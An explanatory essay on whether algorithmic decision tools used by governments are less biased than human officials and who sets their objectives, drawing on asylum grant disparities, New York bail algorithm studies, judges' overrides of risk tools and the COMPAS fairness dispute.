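# Would AI decision tools be less biased than human officials, and who sets their objectives?

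## The claim that machines would decide more fairly than officials

Public authorities in many countries use computer programs when making decisions about individuals. A program may estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, which school applicants will finish their courses, or in which town a newly arrived refugee would settle best. Some programs are short formulas, while others are built with machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past records and applies them to new cases. Governments adopt these programs to make decisions faster, more accurately and more fairly. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, attribute the spread of risk scores in criminal justice partly to worries about human bias, but note that critics have flagged the scores themselves as a source of bias.

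Supporters of AI decision tools point out that a program doesn't get moody or tired. Critics reply that somebody has to tell the program what to look for, and that it then applies that person's priorities to every case. A tool's objective is what it has to predict, maximise or obey, including how much each aim counts relative to the others.

Laid out as an argument, the case for handing decisions over runs like this:

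1. Officials are biased and inconsistent.
2. A tool can be less biased and more consistent than they are.
3. Someone can set the tool's objective without importing anybody's partial priorities.
4. So decisions should pass from officials to tools.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. A tool that was more consistent than every official would still be a poor replacement if its objective were to advance one minister's pet project.

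Each premise needs different evidence. Studies of how officials treat the public show whether officials are biased and inconsistent. To test whether a tool can do better, researchers have compared bail judges with an algorithm, debated the error rates of the COMPAS risk score, and examined how Dutch authorities looked for welfare fraud. It is harder to test whether an objective can be impartial. The relevant evidence comes from the language models that governments buy, attempts to write down a moral objective for public policy, and child-welfare and health-care scores, whose builders had to choose something measurable to predict. Whether decisions should then pass to machines is an open question in Albania and the Emirates, and for legislators who want to keep a human in the decision.

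### How officials treat like cases

Asylum decisions in the United States show unusually clearly how much can depend on the official. Applicants have to show that they would face persecution at home, for example over religion or political opinion, and a clerk assigns each case at random to an asylum officer or an immigration judge. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. They compared officials who worked in the same office and each heard many applicants from the same country. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants, while others granted it in up to 68 percent of their Chinese cases. A Colombian in the Miami immigration court had a 5 percent chance of winning before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another in the same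 building.

Part of the spread in grant rates was associated with the judge's gender and work history. *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience* (Pickens, 2019) uses the same study's data and puts the grant rate at 54 percent for female judges and 37 percent for male judges. Judges who had worked for a non-governmental organisation granted asylum more often, and those who had worked for the government or the immigration service granted it less often.

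In December 2017, the Center for Gender and Refugee Studies' *Recent TRAC Reports Reinforce the Conclusion that Asylum Decision-Making Remains Arbitrary* cited new research from Syracuse University that found that the disparities persisted. For fiscal year 2020, Human Rights First's *USCIS records reveal systemic disparities in asylum decisions* reported a grant rate for Venezuelans of 11 percent in the New York asylum office, compared with 30 percent nationally. Gaps between cities are weaker evidence than gaps within one building. San Francisco judges granted 54 percent of claims between 2000 and 2004 and Atlanta judges 12 percent, but as Reason's *Oh, to Be Chinese in Orlando* pointed out, some of that difference may come from a different mix of refugees.

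The asylum figures measure noise, which is unwanted variation between decisions on like cases, whether by different officials or by one official on different days. Bias is a systematic tilt in decisions for or against a group. To find out whether the Miami court as a whole was biased against Colombians, a researcher would need to know how many of them had a good claim, and nobody knows that. If the right figure was about 46 percent, the 5 percent judge and the 88 percent judge would average out almost exactly right, with hardly any bias between them, but an applicant's outcome would still depend on which judge they happened to get.

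Measuring bias requires cases that differ only in the person's group. For *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (2017), Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos created such cases by emailing 19,079 local offices across the United States in the spring of 2015. They wrote mostly to school districts, libraries and sheriffs' offices, with simple questions about opening hours or the papers needed to enrol a child. They signed half the emails with a distinctively white name, such as Greg Walsh, and half with a distinctively black one, such as DeShawn Jackson. Almost 72 percent of the white-named senders got a reply. The rate for black-named senders was nearly 4 percentage points lower, and the replies they got were less likely to be cordial. The gap in reply rates was widest at sheriffs' offices.

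Names were assigned to offices at random, so a gap of that kind is bias. Giulietti and colleagues also tested whether officials were simply inferring poverty from the name. They sent a second wave of emails that mentioned the sender's occupation, and checked whether black recipients were more likely to answer black senders. Both checks pointed towards animus, though the researchers call the evidence suggestive. Ignoring an email is much less serious than refusing a benefit, but people who never learn how a service works often don't claim it. The experiment also found noise, since more than a quarter of the white-named senders got no reply either.

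Officials are inconsistent, sometimes wildly, and in at least some services they are also biased. A fixed formula removes the inconsistency because it always gives the same file the same score, but it doesn't correct any bias in the formula itself. A Colombian in Miami could at least hope to be assigned the other judge, but that chance disappears when every office uses the same tool. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* describes a similar problem in private hiring, where many employers rely on the same vendor. It reports adverse impact on Black and Asian applicants and warns that shared tools can shut the same people out everywhere they apply.

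Other evidence from hiring points the opposite way. In a field experiment reported in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) found several cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments that they did not find in the AI's. A tool can be less biased than the people it replaces, but whether a particular tool is depends on how its developers built it.

### How a scoring tool is made

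A scoring tool turns a file into a number. A tax office that receives 10,000 returns a year but has the staff to audit only 500 might want such a tool to help choose which ones.

The builders start with old tax returns whose outcomes are known, which are only the ones that earlier staff chose to audit. If those staff often audited market traders and rarely audited dentists, the records will contain many cheating traders and hardly any cheating dentists, and the software will learn to flag traders more than dentists. Deciding which records are good enough to learn from is a value choice, because the office is deciding whose old habits to carry forward.

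Next, somebody chooses the outcome to predict, which is a much bigger value choice. The office cares about cheating, but its database has no column for that. It may have one for whether the auditor found any error and another for how much money the office recovered. Either can serve as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the office cares about. A tool that predicts errors will tend to send auditors to people who are bad at forms, while one that predicts money recovered will send them to people who have money. No amount of data can settle which is the better use of an auditor's time. In child welfare and health care, the choice of proxy has gone badly wrong.

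The builders also judge what is fair when they choose which facts the software may use. Leaving out ethnicity does not prevent the software from using it indirectly. AlgorithmWatch's *Discrimination by AI in algorithmic hiring* explains that language skills, education or work experience can reveal a person's origin, age or gender, and that this indirect discrimination is hard to detect.

The software then looks for combinations of facts that went with the outcome in the past and calculates how much weight to give each. If the scores are well calibrated, a score of 0.30 means that about 30 in 100 returns with that score had the outcome. Even at this stage the builders make a value choice, since they can tune the software for overall accuracy alone or also try to even out errors between groups.

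A score changes nothing until someone sets a threshold, the level above which the office treats a return differently. The office can make two mistakes: it can audit an honest taxpayer, or it can miss a cheat. Call the harm of the first mistake *a* and the harm of the second *b*, and let *p* be the score. Leaving a return alone risks an expected harm of *p* × *b*, and auditing it risks (1 − *p*) × *a*. Auditing does less expected harm when

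*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If missing a cheat and troubling an honest person are equally bad, the threshold for an audit is 0.5. An official who thinks missing a cheat is four times worse should audit every return that scores above 0.2, and one who thinks troubling an honest person is four times worse should audit only those above 0.8. Only one of these three officials would audit the return that scored 0.30, although they all trust the same software. Many offices would skip the formula and audit the 500 highest-scoring returns because they have staff for 500. The person who set the staffing budget has then decided how to weigh the two mistakes, probably without realizing it.

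Finally, the office decides how to act on the score. For the same score, it could open an audit, freeze a refund, or phone the taxpayer and offer help with the form.

### Advising an official, or replacing one

A decision-support tool advises an official, who makes the decision and can override the advice. With delegation, the tool's output takes effect without a separate human decision. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe most public-sector algorithms as decision support, especially where the stakes are high.

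In practice, the difference between a tool that supports decisions and one that makes them is a matter of degree. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) reports an online experiment in which participants read about policing, school admissions or refugee placement. It described four procedures: an official decided without a computer, an official always did their own analysis alongside the computer's, an official usually relied on the computer's assessment and only sometimes looked into the case, or the computer decided and no human could override it. Participants rated the procedure in which the official always did their own analysis alongside the computer's as the fairest, and the computer alone as the least fair. The procedure in which the official usually relied on the computer is hard to classify, because it is nominally decision support but the computer's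 assessment settles most cases.

Officials may come to defer to a biased tool without anyone planning it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured one race. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, people who worked without AI, or with a neutral one, picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With a severely biased AI, people chose its preferred candidates about 90 percent of the time, though they were free to disagree. These were volunteers in an online task, not trained civil servants whose decisions can be appealed, so the 90 percent figure may not carry over to a government office. The result is still a reason to worry about relying on officials to catch a tool's mistakes.

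The public may not catch a bad algorithm either. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants saw an algorithm as less fair than a human judge, but the gap vanished when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, except among Black liberals, for whom it only narrowed. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer can make a bad algorithm seem legitimate.

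The tools discussed so far give a score or a recommendation on a set question, whereas a language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, answers written instructions in words. A government can use one on a benefit claim or a tender without first choosing a single target outcome. The model's objective, so far as it has one, comes from the large amounts of text its developer trains it on, the developer's later training towards preferred answers, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer or the customer places ahead of each request. Its answers can also change with the wording of the question, so a government that replaces a formula with a chatbot may lose some of the consistency it wanted.

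### "Human algorithms" and digital ones

In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, the American lawyers Coglianese and Lai (2022) make the best case for the tools. They argue that critics hold software to a standard that no government has ever met. In their view, officials follow algorithms too, because a brain processes information by steps that nobody can inspect, and a legislature or an agency reaches its decisions through procedures. These "human algorithms" suffer from limited memory, fatigue and racial prejudice, and groups of officials are also prone to groupthink and free riding. Coglianese and Lai therefore consider it a weak objection that a digital tool is opaque or prone to bias, since the human alternative has the same faults. They would ask which of the two will work better at a given task.

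They want officials to go case by case and to show that a tool improves on the status quo before relying on it. They don't conclude that machines should take over. Their shorter essay in The Regulatory Review, *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, lists what has to be in place before officials rely on a tool, including relevant and up-to-date data, careful buying from contractors, and a chance for the public to take part in design and oversight. They also want goals clear enough to specify precisely.

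That last condition is a problem because nobody can say which works better without first deciding what counts as better, and whoever decides that has set the objective. One of the two judges in Miami may have been careless, or they may have disagreed about how much benefit of the doubt a frightened person with few documents deserves. A tool would end the disagreement by applying one answer to everybody. Scoring both judges against that answer would make both look deficient, without addressing who chose it. Comparisons of bail judges with an algorithm have the same problem, since a judge may care about more than the outcome that the algorithm predicts.

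Defenders of the tools can reasonably answer that the judges have objectives too, 225 of them, and none is written down. A tool's builders must write theirs into code, where other people can read it, object and demand a change. This is an advantage where the authority publishes the objective and can change it, but the advantage shrinks when a contractor holds the code. It may also shrink politically. In a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* found that citizens hold public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as by a human, but less responsible when the algorithm comes from outside than when it was developed in-house.

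AI decision tools also have no neutral setting. A tool can treat people alike whatever their ethnicity or gender, or it can treat them differently to make up for disadvantage. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI decisions about people* puts this choice at the centre of the debate over AI that chooses between people. The public is split on it. In *Laypeople’s Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), some participants accepted that an algorithm could favour historically marginalised groups in certain contexts, while others called that another form of discrimination. A government therefore takes a side whichever rule it writes into its tool, which is a serious problem for the third premise as it stands. A weaker version might survive, in which the objective takes a side but voters can remove the people who have the power to set, change or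 withdraw it.

Arguments that dwell on human failings can win people over before anyone gets to these questions. Florian Stoeckel of the University of Exeter and three colleagues asked more than 11,000 people in Austria, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom how likely they thought they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job, once with AI making the decision and once with human recruiters. A random half answered about AI first and the other half about humans first, according to the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*. People who had just thought about human recruiters worried less about AI. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that thinking about AI first made people worry more about human recruiters.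 Both shifts favour AI, but the university's announcements don't give their size.

No respondent had learned anything about how a real system performs. People seem to start with a flattering view of AI. In research by Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza, summarised in PublicPolicy.ie's *Does Interacting with AI Make Us Think More Rationally?*, participants placed AI at 8.35 on a nine-point scale from "feeling" to "reason", and a typical human at 4.33. Stoeckel warns that anyone who wants the public to accept AI could stress officials' shortcomings without ever showing that a particular system is fair. Something similar already happens in hiring, where interviewees in King's College London's *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks* presented AI as a way to expose or reduce human bias. When they admitted that AI had its own risks, they mostly treated them as something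 for the organisation to manage while it kept using the tool.

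## Bail decisions: an algorithm compared with judges

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, set an amount of money the defendant must post to go free, or refuse release. By law, this decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released, which in most places means whether they would miss a court date or commit a new crime.

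Bail is an unusually good place to compare officials with a program, partly because a defendant whom the judge releases either comes back to court or doesn't, whereas nobody ever learns which of the Colombian asylum seekers in Miami had a good claim. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studies bail rather than sentencing because a judge who passes sentence also considers deterrence, retribution and remorse. A program could therefore forecast reoffending better than the judge and still pass worse sentences.

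### The missing outcomes

Comparing the algorithm with judges is hard because courts see how released defendants behave, but not how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose judges notice gang tattoos, which the case files don't mention, and jail every young defendant who has one. The young defendants they release will then all be people without tattoos, most of whom came back to court. Software trained on those records will rate young people in general as safe and recommend releasing the tattooed ones too. It will seem to beat the judges, even though it would release people they were right to jail.

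Kleinberg and colleagues had records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 who then faced a bail decision. They trained their software on defendants whom judges had released, then tested it on cases it had not seen. The software added together the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race or ethnicity, to estimate the probability of failing to appear in court. The researchers call this outcome "crime" for convenience, so their headline reduction in crime for New York is a reduction in missed court dates.

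Court records don't show whether a jailed defendant would have missed court if released. The researchers therefore began with a comparison in which the algorithm could jail people whom judges had released, but could not release anyone whom judges had jailed. For each additional person the algorithm would jail, the records showed whether that person had missed court, and so what jailing them would have prevented.

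That comparison depends on some judges being stricter than others, and on defendants not choosing their judge. Within one courthouse, on the same weekday of the same month, lenient and strict judges saw defendants who looked similar on average. The most lenient fifth of judges released about 83 of every 100 defendants, and the next fifth about 76.

The algorithm picks roughly seven more defendants to jail from the 83 whom the lenient judges released, starting with the riskiest, which leaves 76. The test compares missed court dates among these 76 with those among the 76 whom the stricter judges released. Both groups started as 100 similar defendants, and the same number were jailed from each, so the group with fewer missed court dates was better selected.

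The algorithm was better at choosing whom to jail. By jailing the extra seven people per hundred, the stricter judges reduced failures to appear by 9.9 percent, while the algorithm would have reduced them by 20.1 percent. It could have matched the judges' 9.9 percent by jailing fewer than three extra people per hundred. The strictest fifth of judges jailed 22 more people per hundred than the most lenient fifth and reduced failures to appear by 30.7 percent. The algorithm would have reduced them by 49.8 percent by jailing the same number.

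A judge who releases risky people may simply hate jailing anyone, which would not be a mistake. But a stricter judge should then start by jailing the riskiest people the lenient judge released. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have made all their extra detentions from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants. Only a third of those detentions came from that group, and the rest were spread across the risk scale, including people who were unlikely to miss court.

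This method could overstate the algorithm's performance. It starts from the people whom the lenient judges released, so if those judges were especially good at spotting hidden danger, the algorithm would get credit for their skill. To check, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second version only on people whom the lenient judges had released and used it to predict the behaviour of people whom the stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had been especially skilled, the predictions would have been too optimistic, but they were about right.

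### What the algorithm would have changed in New York

A court that used the algorithm fully would also release some people whom judges now jail. Because no one can observe whether jailed defendants would have returned to court, Kleinberg and colleagues assigned each of them the outcome of released defendants with similar files. The judges had released 73.6 percent of defendants, and for every 100 defendants they saw, 11.3 failed to appear. At the same release rate, the algorithm would have cut failures by 24.7 percent, to about 8.5 per 100. Alternatively, the court could have kept the same failure rate while jailing 15.4 percent of defendants instead of 26.4 percent.

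The tattoo problem applies to these figures, so the researchers also calculated a worst case. They assumed that everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed would certainly have missed court. They report that the reduction in failures then shrinks to 14.4 percent, and the reduction in jailing to 18.5 percent. The failure and jail rates printed beside those percentages in the working paper imply smaller gains, of about 7.5 and 11 percent, so the exact bound is uncertain. The algorithm still does better than the judges on either set of figures, because most of the gain at a fixed release rate comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and their outcomes are in the records.

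Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56 percent of those released then failed to appear. The judges already had a recommendation from New York's six-item checklist, which included whether the defendant had a phone and a local address. The algorithm outperformed each of the 25 judges with the most cases. The gains were smaller but still large in data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, where failure meant a missed court date or a new arrest. There, the algorithm's gain was 18.8 percent fewer failures at the same release rate, or 24.5 percent fewer people in jail at the same failure rate.

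Much of the judges' error seems to be noise. Kleinberg and colleagues trained another program to imitate the judges by predicting from the file whether a judge would release the defendant. It was not trained on whether anyone missed court. Judges could also consider the defendant's manner and anything else the file left out, yet the program's decisions were better than theirs, with roughly half the gains of the algorithm that predicted failures. Averaging across many judges could explain some of that improvement, but programs that imitated individual judges also did better than the actual decisions. On average, whatever made judges depart from their usual practice in a particular case made their decisions worse.

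All the gains assume that judges follow every recommendation. Kleinberg and colleagues say that their figures are for the potential gain, and that only pilots could show how much a court would actually gain.

### Race in the New York results

Minorities made up 88.9 percent of the defendants New York's judges jailed, and would have made up 90.1 percent under a risk algorithm. The Black share would have risen from 57.3 to 59.8 percent, while the Hispanic share would have fallen slightly. Many critics expected such an algorithm to jail even more Black and Hispanic defendants, but Kleinberg and colleagues regard these differences as very small given the sampling variability in their test cases.

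The researchers then tried versions with limits on the racial make-up of the jail population. The risk predictions stayed the same, but the program ranked white, Black and Hispanic defendants separately and stopped detaining members of a minority group once it had detained a set number of them.

| Who goes to jail | Fewer failures to appear than under the judges | Black share of jail | Hispanic share of jail | Minority share of jail |
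|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' own decisions | – | 57.3% | 31.6% | 88.9% |
| Algorithm, no limits | 24.7% | 59.8% | 30.2% | 90.1% |
| Algorithm, same racial shares as the judges | 24.6% | 57.3% | 31.6% | 88.9% |
| Algorithm, equal release rates for all groups | 23.0% | 48.8% | 33.2% | 82.0% |
| Algorithm, each share held to the lower of the judges' figure and the group's share of defendants | 22.7% | 48.8% | 31.6% | 80.4% |

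Even the tightest limits shrink the reduction in missed court dates by only about two percentage points. With the program, a court could have jailed fewer minority defendants and had fewer missed court dates than it did under the judges' decisions. But the program achieves this by openly using race after it has made its predictions. When each group has its own cut-off, the program can jail a white defendant and release a Black defendant with a higher predicted risk.

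### Defendants with the same true risk

The make-up of a jail doesn't reveal how an algorithm treats two people who would behave the same way. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, set out to measure this in New York. By equal true risk they mean that two defendants would both do the same thing if released: either both would miss court or have a new arrest, or neither would. Let *m* be the share of all defendants who would do so. Let *g* be the gap between the release rates that the algorithm recommends for white and Black defendants who would stay out of trouble, and *h* the same gap among defendants who wouldn't. The measure of discrimination is then

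Δ = (1 − *m*) × *g* + *m* × *h*.

If Δ is zero, the algorithm treats white and Black defendants of equal true risk alike on average. If Δ is positive, it treats white defendants more favorably.

Outcomes are missing here too, because nobody can know whether jailed defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if released. Arnold and colleagues imagine a judge who releases everybody. Defendants are assigned to judges almost at random, so that judge's cases would show the average risk of each racial group. No such judge exists, but the 268 New York judges in the sample had widely differing release rates. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100 percent. They estimated that 34.6 percent of white defendants and 43.6 percent of Black defendants would miss court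 or be arrested again if everyone were released. They used a second set of extrapolations to estimate how closely the algorithm's recommendations matched this misconduct in each group.

A gradient-boosted algorithm like the one Kleinberg and colleagues used was set to release 73 percent of defendants, the same share as the judges released. Its Δ was about 8 percentage points, around three-quarters of the raw gap in its recommended release rates. A simpler tool, inspired by one that many American courts use, had a gap of 6.7 points. Neither tool used race as an input.

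The 8-point gap came mostly from defendants who would have missed court or been arrested if released. Among them, the algorithm was more likely to release white defendants. Among those who would have kept their court dates and avoided arrest, the gap was statistically detectable only when the algorithm released relatively few defendants. Someone who worries mainly about jailing harmless people might therefore find the gap less alarming than someone who thinks risky defendants deserve equal treatment too. Different base rates between groups also make it hard to satisfy every definition of fairness at once, a conflict that dominated the argument over COMPAS.

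Arnold, Dobbie and Hull applied the same idea to New York's judges in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022). They found that about two-thirds of the difference between the judges' release rates for white and Black defendants reflected unequal treatment of people with the same true risk. They also found signs of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which a decision-maker uses race as a clue to risk. The judges released 76.7 percent of white defendants and 69.5 percent of Black defendants, so unequal treatment accounts for a little under 5 percentage points of the gap. This estimate is rough because it ignores differences between courts and dates, but it suggests that the judges were less unequal than the algorithm, which had a gap of 8 points.

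The New York findings on whether the algorithm was less biased than the judges are mixed. The algorithm was much better at identifying defendants who would miss court, and a court could have tuned it to jail fewer minority defendants than the judges did. Without that tuning, it probably treated Black defendants of equal true risk worse than the judges did. Supporters who cite only the first finding leave out that someone has to do the tuning.

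### Judges who overrule the tool

Judges never used the New York algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies one that judges did use, in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to adopt a bail risk tool. The study covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The tool adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, and gives each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of being arrested again. It then recommends release, sometimes with regular check-ins, or detention.

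Judges can overrule the tool for any reason. They did so in 18 percent of cases, jailing 12 percent of the people it recommended releasing and freeing 54 percent of those it recommended detaining. A judge might overrule the tool because of information it lacks, or only because the judge prefers to jail more people, or fewer. To separate these two explanations, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's decisions with those the tool would have made at the same release rate. A judge who agreed with the tool about who was riskier, and differed only on how many people to release, would do as well as the tool in this comparison.

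About 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool, and 69 percent did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants. On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, by 2.4 percentage points, about 15 percent of the usual rate. If the city had released everyone, an estimated 14.7 percent would have committed misconduct, compared with 15.9 percent of the people judges did release. The difference is within the margin of error, but if judges had been good at detaining the riskiest defendants, releasing everyone should have raised the rate noticeably.

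The remaining 10 percent of judges, about six people, did better than the tool, though this estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. Their success doesn't look like pure luck, because judges who did well relative to the tool in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half. The judges who beat the tool were generally fairer by race as well as more accurate, releasing white and Black defendants of equal true risk at more similar rates than the tool would have. Of all the judges, about a third were fairer than the tool by this measure.

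The better judges differed from their colleagues in how they used the information that the tool ignores, such as the defendant's address and the interviewing officer's notes, which judges get in a report on each case. They overruled the tool no less often, had no more experience, and treated the facts that the tool uses in much the same way. The weaker judges were harder on people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though these facts were weak predictors of risk, and easier on people with warning signs that did predict trouble. They also relied more on cash bail, which requires guessing what a defendant can afford, while the better judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance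 abuse and money.

The weaker judges let irrelevant events affect their decisions. Judges occasionally hear a case in which a defendant out on pretrial release is arrested for a killing or another violent felony of the most serious class. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case provides almost no information about the next defendants. In the four shifts after such a case, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but no other feature of a judge's background helped to predict who would be good.

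A minority of judges can therefore improve on a tool by overriding it. A court that abolished overrides would prevent the other judges' mistakes but lose the skill of its best judges. To keep only the good overrides, it would first have to collect years of data on each judge. The hearings in this city also lasted under five minutes, prosecutors almost never attended, and the judges usually made up their minds beforehand from the report. Judges who question a defendant and hear from both sides might learn more useful information. The city's results are not very reassuring about simple tools either, since Angelova and colleagues found that a more sophisticated algorithm would have beaten 95 percent of the judges.

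### What happens when courts adopt a tool

In a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, researchers randomly assigned eight of 16 judges to receive bail guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those judges' decisions moved towards the guidelines. Kleinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges had been making mistakes, because judges pursuing some other aim that the predictions ignored should have carried on as before.

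Judges may have other reasons to follow a recommendation. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 points at the score where the tool's advice switched from release to detention. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2023) used a natural experiment in Kentucky to separate the effect of the advice from that of the risk information behind it. In borderline cases, judges who received a lenient recommendation were markedly more likely to set lenient bail. Albright suggests that the recommendation lets judges share the blame if a released defendant commits a violent crime. If so, a tool can reduce the blame a judge expects for a mistake even when it gives the judge no new information, and the Philadelphia judges' compliance is weaker evidence that they had been predicting badly.

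Kentucky also shows that adopting a tool may change little. In 2011 the state made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) studied more than a million Kentucky cases and found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people, and the change faded as they returned to old habits. Missed court dates and crime by released defendants also rose, whereas simulations predict gains without this trade-off. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for regional trends. Another paper on the same reform, Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that in initial bail decisions judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants with a moderate score than for white defendants with a similar one.

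A more direct test is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge saw a risk assessment in some cases, chosen at random, and not in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that showing the assessment had little overall effect on bail decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used the same trial and concluded that replacing the judge with the tool would have made cash bail decisions less accurate. That contradicts any general claim that algorithms make better decisions than judges. But the trial covered one county and a simple points-based tool, whereas the New York result comes from a purpose-built algorithm trained on local cases, and the two studies measure accuracy differently. A court considering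 buying a tool would learn more from a trial of that tool than from either study.

### Who decided what the tools should predict

Legislators set limits on an algorithm's objective when they write bail law, but researchers have read New York's law differently. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, New York was one of a handful of states where judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court. Arnold and colleagues, who used data from the same state agencies, write that judges there could also consider the risk of new crime. Each team trained its algorithm to fit its own reading. A contractor building a tool for a court could interpret the law in its own way too, and few defendants would notice.

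The algorithm's results depend on which outcome it is trained to predict. At the judges' release rate, the version that Kleinberg and colleagues trained to predict missed court dates reduced them by 24.7 percent and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3 percent. The version trained to predict those arrests reduced them by 57.3 percent but missed court dates by only 3.4 percent. Both versions beat the judges on both measures, so a court could defend either as an improvement. But they would jail different people, and somebody has to decide how to weigh missed court dates against violent crimes.

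Judges may have been making that trade-off all along, so scoring them on a single outcome could be unfair. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison with missed court dates alone, with new arrests alone, and with each kind of misconduct weighted by an estimate of its cost to society. In the weighted version, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the tool. The result therefore depends little on how a court ranks the kinds of misconduct, but it does assume that nothing else should count. The law in that city requires this. For example, a judge there may not release a mother because her children need her, unless that affects whether she will return to court.

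None of these outcome variables measures what jail does to the defendant. Kleinberg and colleagues mention lost freedom, harm to families, worse job prospects and a higher chance of a guilty verdict. These harms can influence the algorithm's recommendations only through where the threshold for detention is set. The mid-Atlantic city developed its own tool and set it to recommend detention for anyone with the top risk score for a new arrest, about 16 percent of defendants, whatever their score for missing court. Judges released more than half of those people, so in practice the city's threshold was advice to 62 judges who each had their own.

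Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a warning that would go off whenever a New York judge was about to release a defendant whose risk of missing court was above a set threshold. With a threshold of 40 percent, about 3 more defendants per hundred would be jailed and missed court appearances would fall by 12 percent. With a threshold of 31 percent, nearly 7 more per hundred would be jailed and missed appearances would fall by 23 percent. The researchers leave the choice between the two to policymakers. About seven in ten of the defendants just above the 31 percent threshold would have turned up in court.

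## The COMPAS risk score: fairness measures that cannot all be met

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that American judges and parole boards have relied on for years, unlike the experimental New York bail algorithm. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that more than a million offenders have been assessed with it since 1998. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which sold it, denied this. Each had figures to support its claim, by different measures of fairness, and researchers soon proved that hardly any tool could satisfy both measures.

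After an arrest, the defendant answers 137 questions, including whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS turns the answers into two scores from 1 to 10, one for reoffending in general and one for violent reoffending. Northpointe, now called Equivant, labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. It designed the general score to predict a new misdemeanor or felony within two years.

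### ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica's reporters chose Broward County, Florida, partly because its courts used COMPAS mainly for pretrial release decisions and partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they obtained the scores of everyone the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated a medium or high score as a flag because Northpointe told agencies in its guide that those scores deserve more attention. The table gives the results for Black and white defendants, with base rates calculated from ProPublica's counts.

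| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders whom COMPAS missed (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its accusation on the two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a medium or high score, and white defendants who did reoffend were far more likely than Black ones to get a low score.

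Northpointe pointed to the last row, where the two groups are nearly equal. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls this property predictive parity. Anthony Flores and two colleagues, who also defended COMPAS, found that it was calibrated, meaning that each score from 1 to 10 corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova confirmed both results, at least approximately, on ProPublica's data.

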